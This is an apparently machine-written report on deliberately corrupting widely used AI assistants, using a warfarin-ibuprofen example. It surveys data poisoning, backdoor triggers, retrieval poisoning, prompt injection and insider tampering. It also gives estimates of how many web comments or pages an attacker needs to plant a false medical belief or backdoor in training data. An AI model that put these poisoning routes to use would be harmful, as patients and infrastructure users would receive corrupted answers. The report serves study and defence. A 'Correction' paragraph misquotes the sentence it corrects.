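# Deliberate corruption of widely used AI assistants as a strategic threat: medicine and infrastructure

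## Terms, targets and possible attackers

An AI assistant is a language model that a company offers as a product, together with its instructions, search tools and memory. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are well-known examples. Corruption of an assistant is deliberate interference that makes it give answers or take actions that an attacker wants. Assistants also make mistakes without interference, and these can do just as much damage, but an attacker chooses the error and may also choose the victims. Because a handful of assistants serve most users, an attacker who corrupts one can reach a very large number of people at once.

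Suppose a man on warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore back and asks an AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen. The correct answer is that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and that he should talk to a doctor or pharmacist first. An attacker wants the assistant to say that the combination is fine. This is an everyday question, and in a survey covered by Today's Hospitalist, 68% of physicians wanted patients to use AI for questions about medications and side effects. The attacker could introduce the false answer at several points, which are easier to see once it is clear how an assistant produces an answer.

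### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what text the model is likely to produce next after any given text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of them. The developer runs web-scale text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model better predicts the next word. For many models, much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. From many such pages, a model can develop a tendency to follow a question about warfarin and ibuprofen with a warning, without anyone storing that warning in a particular place.

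A pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant trained to answer questions helpfully. In this stage the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and usually also uses some method of rating answers so that training favours the better ones. A hospital or software firm may then fine-tune the model again on its own medical material.

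After that the weights normally stay fixed until the next round of training, but the answer still depends on the text that the model receives along with the question. That text includes system instructions, which the company running the product writes and the user usually never sees. It may also include web pages or stored documents that software fetches at the time of the question, which is called retrieval, and notes from earlier conversations, which are called memory. Since July 2026, US users have also been able to connect their medical records and let ChatGPT draw on their medications and lab results, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI warns there that a drug may stay on the medication list after the patient has stopped taking it. That would be an ordinary error, but a false entry planted in that list could mislead the assistant in the same way.

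### Where the false claim can get in

The earliest point at which an attacker can corrupt a model is during training, through data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation for this. Let *x* be an input and *y* the proper output. The attacker applies a trigger function *T* to the input and a function *L* to the output, so that the training data contain the pair (*T*(*x*), *L*(*y*)). After training, the model still gives *y* for *x*, but for *T*(*x*) it gives the attacker's answer, *L*(*y*). This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present. The man with the sore back would get the correct warning unless his question happened to contain the trigger.

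The attacker can also leave the input unchanged, so that *T*(*x*) = *x*, which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger. An attack that aims to make a model favour a false claim in ordinary use, with no special cue, is usually called belief manipulation, and everyone who asks about the two drugs may get the wrong answer. It reaches more people than a backdoor does but is easier to catch, since any tester who asks the plain question will see it. A backdoored model can pass the same test, and attackers try to make sure it does. The measures in the Fendley and colleagues review include "clean performance", meaning how closely the poisoned model matches a healthy one on untouched inputs, and persistence, meaning how well the planted behaviour survives later training on clean data. The trigger can also be a feature such as sentence structure, so a search of the data for strange strings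 will miss some backdoors.

Anyone who runs a model that somebody else built risks running one that was deliberately corrupted. An attacker who controls the training procedure can build bad behaviour into the weights before distributing them. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, to distinguish it from tampering with data alone. The four most popular models on Hugging Face, a public repository, had over 250 million downloads in total by the review's count. If a clinic builds its own assistant on a corrupted model, the assistant can inherit the bad behaviour.

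An attacker who corrupts retrieved sources needs no access to training. The attacker publishes a false page and waits for the search tool to fetch it. The combination of warfarin and ibuprofen would be a poor target, because reliable pages on it are plentiful and a false one would have to outrank them. A new drug or a rare combination is an easier target. Such a subject is a data void, meaning that few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. An invented disease is the extreme case, and one called bixonimania has already appeared in assistants' answers. Some medical systems check claims against a knowledge graph, a database of checked relations such as which drug treats which disease. This helps as long as nobody has tampered with the graph.

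Prompt injection is text hidden in material the assistant reads, which the assistant follows as if it were an instruction. It reaches the assistant by the same route as a false page, but a false page works by supplying bad evidence. Prompt injection can work because the model receives system instructions, the user's question and the fetched page all as text, and training it to keep commands and evidence apart does not fully solve the problem. The page that carries the instruction need not mention either drug.

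Attackers may also be insiders with legitimate access to the training data, the weights, the system instructions or the document store. Changing a single line of the system instructions could affect every user of a product within minutes, though the company could reverse the change just as quickly once somebody noticed it. An operator can also block a bad page or delete a false memory, but false information in the weights is harder to correct and may require retraining or abandoning the model.

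### From memetic warfare to text written for machines

Military writers were interested in contagious ideas long before AI assistants existed. Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a piece of culture that people pass on by imitation. Vice's history of the subject traces the US military's interest to the years after 2001 and the "war of ideas" with Islamist groups. In 2005 Michael Prosser, then a major in the Marine Corps, wrote *Memetics: A Growth Industry in US Military Operations* as an assignment for the Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Prosser proposed a "Meme Warfare Center", according to the article *Memetic warfare* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A year later a contractor began work for a Defense Department agency on what Robotic Technology Inc.'s *Military Memetics* describes as a scientific basis for predicting and controlling memes.

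The phrase "memetic warfare" had appeared in a title by 2010, when B. J. Hancock published "Memetic Warfare: The Future of War" in the *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin*. It reached a wider audience through *It's time to embrace memetic warfare* (Giesea, 2016), an article in the journal of NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga. Giesea wanted Western governments to use trolling and memes against the Islamic State. CNA, a US research organisation, studied the idea for use in government influence campaigns. It preferred the milder term "memetic engagement" and judged that research on the subject was still at an early stage.

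In all of this, the target is a human mind. A meme succeeds only if people find it funny or striking enough to pass on. Text aimed at an assistant can work without amusing anyone, as long as a crawler or search tool collects it. The assistant then restates the claim in its own fluent prose to a person who may never see the original page.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) gives an example of such text from the summer of 2026, retelling *Guardian* reporting on a website that presented itself as a US think tank. In nine days the site published more than half a million words in about a hundred "reports", 73 of them within two days and none with a byline. That much unsigned text, published that quickly, was probably not meant for human readers. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote that an advertising firm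 had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The *Guardian* described the purpose as priming chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

This is good evidence of a funded attempt, but weak evidence that it had an effect. The column goes too far in assuming that whatever a chatbot takes in from the web will enter its training data permanently. A page must first get through the developer's collection and filtering, and even then it is one among billions. A page can reach an assistant faster through retrieval. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda in bulk in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the best-known suspected case. Marketers call their efforts to get assistants to mention a client "generative engine optimization",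 and the line between the two practices is not sharp.

### What an attacker might want

An attacker who uses this kind of propaganda wants many people to believe a claim, so the assistant has to stay popular and trusted, and the false answer has to sound like its other answers. Belief manipulation and false sources suit this aim. Partial success is still useful to the attacker, because a popular assistant that repeats the claim one time in five repeats it to many people.

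Targeted harm requires more precision. The attacker might want a certain group of patients to take the wrong dose, or the engineers at one utility to apply a dangerous setting. Secrecy matters more than reaching many users. A backdoor suits this aim in theory, but the attacker must get the cue into the victim's question and then rely on nobody checking the answer.

An attacker who wants to destroy trust in the tool needs publicity instead of secrecy. A few proven false answers about medicines might be enough to make a hospital switch its assistant off. Even a believable false claim to have corrupted the model might have the same effect, because a developer would find it very hard to prove that a model contains no backdoor. This aim probably deserves more attention than it gets, because it requires fewer resources than the others and warnings about the other dangers also reduce trust in the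 tool.

### Who could do it, and with what access

The table lists the kinds of attacker. It is a judgement based on the access each entry point requires, not a count of known attacks.

| Attacker | Access it can plausibly get | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| States | Mass publishing through contractors; hacking of developers and suppliers; recruited or planted insiders | Any of the aims above |
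| Companies | Their own websites, paid articles, product documents that assistants retrieve | Favourable answers about a product, bad ones about a rival |
| Activists | Web pages, openly editable reference works, public datasets | Pushing a claim; discrediting AI |
| Criminals | False pages, doctored model files, stolen passwords | Fraud, sale of false remedies, extortion |
| Insiders | Training data, weights, system instructions or document stores, depending on the job | Grievance, conviction or payment |

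Every attacker in the table can publish on the web, so retrieved sources and hidden instructions are likely to be the most common routes of attack. The same attackers can also poison pretraining data through the web, but they can't know which pages a developer will keep, and they may wait months for a model that shows any result. Only the developer's staff and people who can hack or bribe their way in have direct access to the weights of a leading commercial model, and a state has the best chance of getting in this way. The categories overlap because the insider who does the damage may be working for an attacker in another row.

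### Why medicine and infrastructure

Medicine stands out as a target because so many people already ask AI assistants about their health. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That is the company's count of its own users, but independent data also suggest that health questions are common. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of US volunteers and found that one in ten was mainly about health, a larger share than for any other subject.

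Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. 22% of adults use them for information about treatments, and 15% for help in deciding whether to go to a doctor. If the assistant wrongly reassures someone in that last group, a clinician may never see the mistake. Only 5% of the health users called the information unhelpful. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, found that 29% of adults turn to chatbots for health advice at least monthly.

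(Correction: the sentence above that begins "That last group" is garbled. It should read: "In that last group a false answer may go uncaught: if the assistant wrongly reassures them, no clinician may see the mistake.")

These users are also concentrated on very few products. *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, from EMARKETER, cites a January 2026 survey in which 84% of US consumers who use AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini.

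Doctors are the natural check on an AI assistant's false answers, but they increasingly consult AI too. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices. That figure includes a lot of note-taking, and EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* gives a lower figure of 72% for those with at least one known use. The 39% who use AI to summarise research and standards of care matter more here, since a false source could affect a patient's treatment that way.

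The best data on what clinicians ask come from OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. A French-language commentary on the study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), adds that a third of the questions concerned treatment and that 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. Clinicians are least likely to spot a false answer to questions outside their field. The study measured use, not accuracy, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

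The case for treating infrastructure as a target depends less on how many people use assistants there than on how many people each user's work affects. An engineer who asks an assistant about a relay setting or a water-treatment control may be acting for a whole city, and a wrong answer can harm residents who have never used an assistant. Much of the equipment is specialised, and its documentation is sparse or private, so data voids are likely. Operators can also connect an assistant to tools that change settings or run code, so a corrupted output may take effect before anyone has read it.

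## How false web text gets into training and changes a model

An attacker who wants a model to learn the false claim that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together must get it through several steps, some of which discard text. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, must first visit the page where the claim appears. Extraction software then removes menus and code and keeps what looks like readable text. Filters drop pages that are too short, too repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. The developer splits the remaining pages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model on them. Post-training may then weaken whatever effect the claim had.

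Researchers have mostly measured these steps one at a time. None of the pretraining experiments below involved a leading commercial model, because outsiders can't train one and the companies don't publish their filters.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could have poisoned datasets then in use.

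Their first method exploits datasets that contain only web addresses and captions. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images themselves, perhaps years after the list was compiled. Some of the domains lapse in the meantime, and whoever buys one controls what its addresses deliver. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined.

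The other way is through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and they warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the ten datasets then added integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file's digital fingerprint with that of the original. These checks prevent attacks through expired domains on those datasets, but they don't detect false text that was already on a page when the crawler first visited it.

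Wikipedia also appears to give attackers access to a smaller share of training data than it once did. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text and that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one open training corpus, which exposed up to 0.27% of that corpus. In Dolma 3, a newer open corpus, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first counts tokens and the second counts documents, and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight. Still, most of a modern corpus comes from ordinary web pages, so an attacker who wants to plant a large amount of text has to get it into those pages.

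### Public comments as a route

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied a way to get false text into training data without owning any of the pages it appears on. Many websites let strangers post comments, and a crawler copies these along with the article. The usual filters score the page as a whole, so a false comment can get through because the article above it is decent.

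Their method, called HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text aimed at a random web page ends up in a training corpus. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text got through the step before:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They also took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with test comments averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard extraction tool. The tool kept 71.9% of the test comments.

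The filters did most of the damage. The team used the ones behind Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained. Together that is 5.5%. A further check for duplicate documents made no difference. The whole estimate is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

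Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%) is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison slightly overstates the attacker's reach, because it holds only if somebody has tried to comment on every page in the crawl.

The figure is more useful for estimating how many attempts an attacker needs. If *n* poisoned documents must reach the corpus and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the estimate is about *n*/*p* attempts. For 250 documents, a number taken from a backdoor experiment described below, that is 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

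The count of 190,000 pages includes pages with no comment section. An attacker who skips those would post on about 6,500 pages, well within what automated spam already does. But in the paper's tally of comment platforms, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. Counting only those would raise the 190,000 to about 850,000. Moderators and spam filters would raise it further, but Graf and colleagues could not measure their effect because they posted only to private test copies of blogging software to avoid harming real sites.

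The estimate also depends on a single set of filters, and a commercial developer's may be stricter or looser. But ordinary quality filters in general probably respond little to whether a comment is true. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not far above the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. When the team had a language model revise false comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, the survival rate did not improve significantly either. Whether a page passes seems to depend mainly on the rest of its content. Graf and colleagues suggest filters that treat comments separately, which are discussed later with the other technical defences. Researchers have also found state propaganda in Common Crawl, so the early steps of the path have occurred outside the laboratory.

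### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues found that automated adverts don't work as a way to get text into training data, even though anyone can buy space on other people's pages. Common Crawl stores a page as the server first sends it, before the browser runs any scripts, and at that point an automated advert is usually an empty box. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, they found no text adverts. They then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a sealed frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 6% contained readable text, none of it from an advertiser. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or adverts that a publisher places by hand.

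A developer may add another step and have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues passed poisoned pages through such a rewriter, GPT-4o-mini, and checked what was left:

| Planted text | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger for unsafe answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
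| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 1.0% |

A rewriter discards odd strings but keeps the meaning of the text, so it works well against crude backdoors and poorly against plain false claims, such as a false statement that two drugs are safe together. Adding rewriting would lower a false claim's chance of inclusion only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

### What planted comments did to small models

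To test whether comments included in training data affect a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They mixed in comments favouring one company over a rival, using one pair each of carmakers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers. The comments made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. They then tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a new sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about 50% of the time.

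The pretrained models shifted clearly. At 1.3 billion parameters, the clean model scored 52.5%. Comments that made up 0.001% of tokens raised the score to 63.7%, and comments that made up 0.1% raised it to 71.5%.

The team then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, which removed most of the effect. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest, at 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept under 15%. At lower rates, the 1.3-billion model kept around 18% to 21% of a smaller shift. It ended 2.6 points above its unpoisoned counterpart, but each score rests on only 20 test comparisons per pair of companies, so a difference that small could be noise. Comments written as labelled questions and answers left a small effect in the largest model, but unlabelled comments, which would be the hardest to filter out, left none.

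This is the paper's most reassuring result, but it comes from models that are tiny by current standards and from a single fine-tuning recipe. The claims were also matters of preference, so the training data contained no settled truth to counteract them. It is unknown whether the decline would continue in models a thousand times larger, and experiments on backdoors have found the opposite trend.

### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

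The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers had usually described the attacker's task as controlling some percentage of the training data. On that view, the largest models would be the safest, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage. Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

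The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and the team repeated every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a long run of random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

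The researchers measured the breakdown by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as visible breakdown. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in every size of model. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the effect was about the same.

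The team then tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, by resuming the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point. Again, the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened this backdoor, at a pace that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. The same was true of number and share when they poisoned fine-tuning data, even as the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

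In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, a question Souly and colleagues had left untested a year earlier. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including poisoned text meant to make a trigger set off a harmful action, and then turned them into software agents with clean post-training. With poison at 0.1% of tokens and the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With the other kind of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 10.5%. On ordinary prompts the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones, and they did as well on tests of ability.

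Some effect remained in the largest model even at 0.0005% of tokens, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. So a small amount of text can plant a triggered behaviour that outlasts clean post-training, at least in models of this size, and the behaviour gets stronger as the model grows. The preferences that Graf and colleagues studied showed the opposite pattern. A likely reason is that clean post-training examples teach a model how to answer ordinary questions but never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the response to it.

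The estimate of 190,000 pages also compares texts of very different lengths. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment is about 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, and not just the number of pieces, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match their 250 documents, and would have to try about 6.5 million pages. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps containing poison is important, which would favour many short pieces. Nobody has tested a backdoor made of comments at that scale.

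### Why a medical fact is harder to overturn

The gibberish experiment does not show that 250 web pages could make a model stop giving the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen. Its trigger was a string that appeared nowhere else in the training data. Random text followed it every time, so adding clean text supplied no counterexamples. In contrast, every page that gives the correct warning contradicts the false warfarin claim, and a larger corpus contains more such pages.

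Suppose a corpus contains *t* true statements and *f* false ones on some point, and a model repeats them in proportion to how often they appear. It would then give the false answer with probability *f*/(*f* + *t*). For a trigger, *t* is zero, so the model would give the planted response as soon as it had learned it. But if 10,000 pages carry the correct warning, 250 false ones would produce the wrong answer about 2.4% of the time, and the attacker would need 10,000 false pages to reach 50%.

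Real models don't reproduce frequencies this exactly, but the balance between true and false statements does matter. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, took models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that already knew certain facts and trained them further on a mixture of true and false versions. They counted how often the model then came out with the false version:

| False share of the statements about the fact | Wrong answers |
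|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

When true and false statements were evenly split, the correct answer still had an advantage. The change also tended to come suddenly, after long stretches in which more false text made no visible difference. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, contrary to the usual expectation that well-known facts are safest. The experiment used only 52 items and trained only on statements about them, so the results might not hold when false claims are scattered through a large corpus.

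Part of the advantage of true answers may come from the variety of false ones. People who are right about a drug mostly write the same thing, while those who are wrong make different mistakes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows that if half the answers in the data are correct and the other half are spread over *N* different errors, each error has a probability of only 0.5/*N*. A coordinated attacker removes that advantage by repeating one error. Beyond this arithmetic, the paper also reports that when the false answers followed a pattern the model could learn, the combined weight of correct answers fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it, though the correct answer still outweighed the particular false one chosen.

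Zhang and colleagues first released the best-known test of false beliefs planted in pretraining in 2024. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then applied two kinds of post-training. One set of models learned to favour the wrong answer in 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and an arbitrarily chosen product in 50 product comparisons. The bias was still measurable after post-training. The much lower poisoning rate that people often cite from this paper, 0.001%, was for an attack that made models produce gibberish after a trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not test belief manipulation below 0.1%.

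The 0.1% covered many claims at once, however. If the poison was split evenly among the hundred comparisons, each got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. A single false claim might therefore need much less than 0.1%.

Fine-tuning experiments give the most direct measurement of how much text it takes to teach a model one false fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on documents that all treated a false statement as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model usually began to answer in line with the false fact when trained on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 40,000, it also used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code, and often defended it when another model argued against it.

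The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to the model beforehand. Training instilled subtle technical falsehoods well, but statements that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, needed more documents and remained fragile. The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered, since removing the names of real people and institutions left the results about the same. This suggests that anonymity may not weaken a false comment's effect during training. However, half of the training text concerned one claim. The same documents scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining might have far less effect.

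*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) measured how well a general habit of accepting supplied facts carries over to new ones. Sutradhar and Roger trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 false facts, then put different false facts into its prompt and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt. They reported a belief rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Because the tested facts were not the ones in the training documents, these figures don't show how many documents would plant a particular belief. The gain from the first document is also uncertain, because the paper reports 0.08 for one document but its own table gives 0.08 for the untrained model and 0.21 for one document.

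### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

The evidence suggests that planting a triggered behaviour in a model depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It is not yet known whether this also holds for false beliefs in a large commercial model. If it does, an attacker would need to plant far less false text than if the share mattered.

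Suppose first that the effect depends on the false text's share of the training tokens, and that instilling a false belief takes 0.001% of them. This assumed rate is reasonable because it matches the rough figure per comparison from Zhang and colleagues and is the lowest rate at which Graf and colleagues saw a shift. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or 3 million comments of 50 tokens each. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, the attacker would have to try to post on about 2.3 billion pages. An operation of that size would be hard to hide from the companies that run comment platforms.

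Now suppose the effect depends on the absolute amount of false text, and that the 1 to 5 million tokens from Slocum and colleagues would be enough at any scale. The attacker would then need between 20,000 and 100,000 comments in the corpus. The table lists these cases alongside the two estimates for a backdoor.

| Assumption | Comments in the corpus | Pages tried at random | Of those, pages with comments |
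|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor needs 250 pieces of any length | 250 | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| Backdoor needs 420,000 tokens | 8,400 | 6.5 million | 220,000 |
| False belief needs 1–5 million tokens at any scale | 20,000–100,000 | 15–77 million | 0.5–2.6 million |
| False belief needs 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens | 3 million | 2.3 billion | 78 million |

Every row depends on the assumptions behind the 0.13%, including that the sites accept the comments and that the developer uses filters like Dolma 3's. The rows also depend on the developer training on everything that passes the filters, and on enough of the effect surviving post-training. Graf and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt the last assumption. The table covers only comments. An attacker who publishes whole pages needs far fewer pages than comments, because each page can hold much more text. The supposed think tank described in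 the previous section published very roughly 700,000 tokens, though it spread them over many reports. The crawler may also skip a new site with no reputation, or the filters may remove its pages.

Graf and colleagues' results hint that the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share of the training data, although they did not set out to test this. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share of poison meant more poisoned text for a larger model. At a share of 0.001%, the shift in the pretrained model grew from 3.0 points at 65 million parameters to 11.2 at 1.3 billion. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens, and they shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. After fine-tuning, the shifts were no longer similar, with 5.5 points left in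 the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger. Model size also varied in these comparisons, so they cannot isolate the effect of the amount of poisoned text.

Researchers describe general damage to a model in terms of the share of its training text that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a random fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, with *C* and *a* fitted to the data. They prove that *a* would normally be 2 in a smooth, well-behaved model, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and drifted with model size and training time. Each comparison used a fixed amount of text, so a larger share of corrupted tokens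 always meant a larger number of them, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The corruption was also random, which would be an inefficient way to plant a specific lie.

Whether a model adopts a false belief may depend on the false text's share of what is written about that subject, rather than its share of the whole corpus. Churina and colleagues' results fit that idea. If it is right, 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens is far more than an attacker needs for an obscure subject and perhaps too little for a famous one. The number of correct pages about warfarin and ibuprofen grows with the web, so an attacker would have to keep adding false ones. In a data void, such as the one around a newly approved drug, the attacker would mainly need enough text for the model to learn the claim at all. Alber and colleagues' experiment with false medical text, described in the next section, bears directly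 on this.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to run an experiment like Souly and colleagues', but with a false claim in place of the trigger. In one set of runs, they would keep the number of false statements fixed while the clean corpus and the number of true statements grew together. In a second set, they would keep the number of true statements fixed too. They would also need to test the models after full post-training. None of the studies above did this.

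## Corrupting a medical model in training or afterwards

In the best-known experiment on planted medical falsehoods, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) at New York University trained language models on data containing fake medical articles and tested whether the models' output became more harmful. An attacker only needs to publish text to attempt this. Researchers who simulated attackers with more access, who could fine-tune a model, edit its weights or change its instructions, got much larger effects.

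### Fake articles in the training data

Alber and colleagues worked with the Pile, a public dataset of 22 text collections, from medical papers to film subtitles, that many developers have used to train language models. The team classed seven of the collections, including Common Crawl, as vulnerable because outsiders can add text to them without expert review. Papers and abstracts from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, supply most of the Pile's mentions of medical concepts, but 27.4% come from the vulnerable collections, according to a summary by the software vendor Amplyfi. The true share may be a little higher, because the team counted Wikipedia as safe, though it acknowledged that vandalism of less popular articles can go unnoticed.

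TechSpot reports that the experiment covered 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In each field the team attacked ten topics and left ten alone for comparison. They used GPT-3.5 to write the fake articles, which imitated research papers and gave advice contrary to accepted medicine. Generating 50,000 of them, at about 600 tokens each, cost less than $100.

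The first seven models had 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean data. For each of the three fields, two more were trained on data that included fake articles, which made up 0.5% of all training tokens for one model and 1% for the other. At 1%, the fake articles came to about 314 million tokens, ten times what 50,000 articles contain, so each article must have appeared around ten times in the training data. Removing duplicates would eliminate most of that repetition, but an attacker could generate more articles.

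To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the opening of a sentence, such as a drug's name followed by "risks", and people reviewed hundreds of the completions. The poisoned models wrote more harmful passages about the attacked topics and, according to TechSpot, about medical subjects that the fake articles had not covered. This spread to other subjects is worse for patients, but it also means the attacker had little control over what the models got wrong.

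The team then looked for the lowest rate that still had an effect, using false articles about vaccines and a model with 4 billion parameters. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, raised harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper that Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 articles needed cost $5 to generate.

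The evidence for an effect at this lowest rate is fairly weak. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for JournalFeed, gives a P value of 0.038. If the poisoning had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 26, and the team tested several rates, which made a chance finding more likely. The higher rates give stronger evidence that false medical text does damage.

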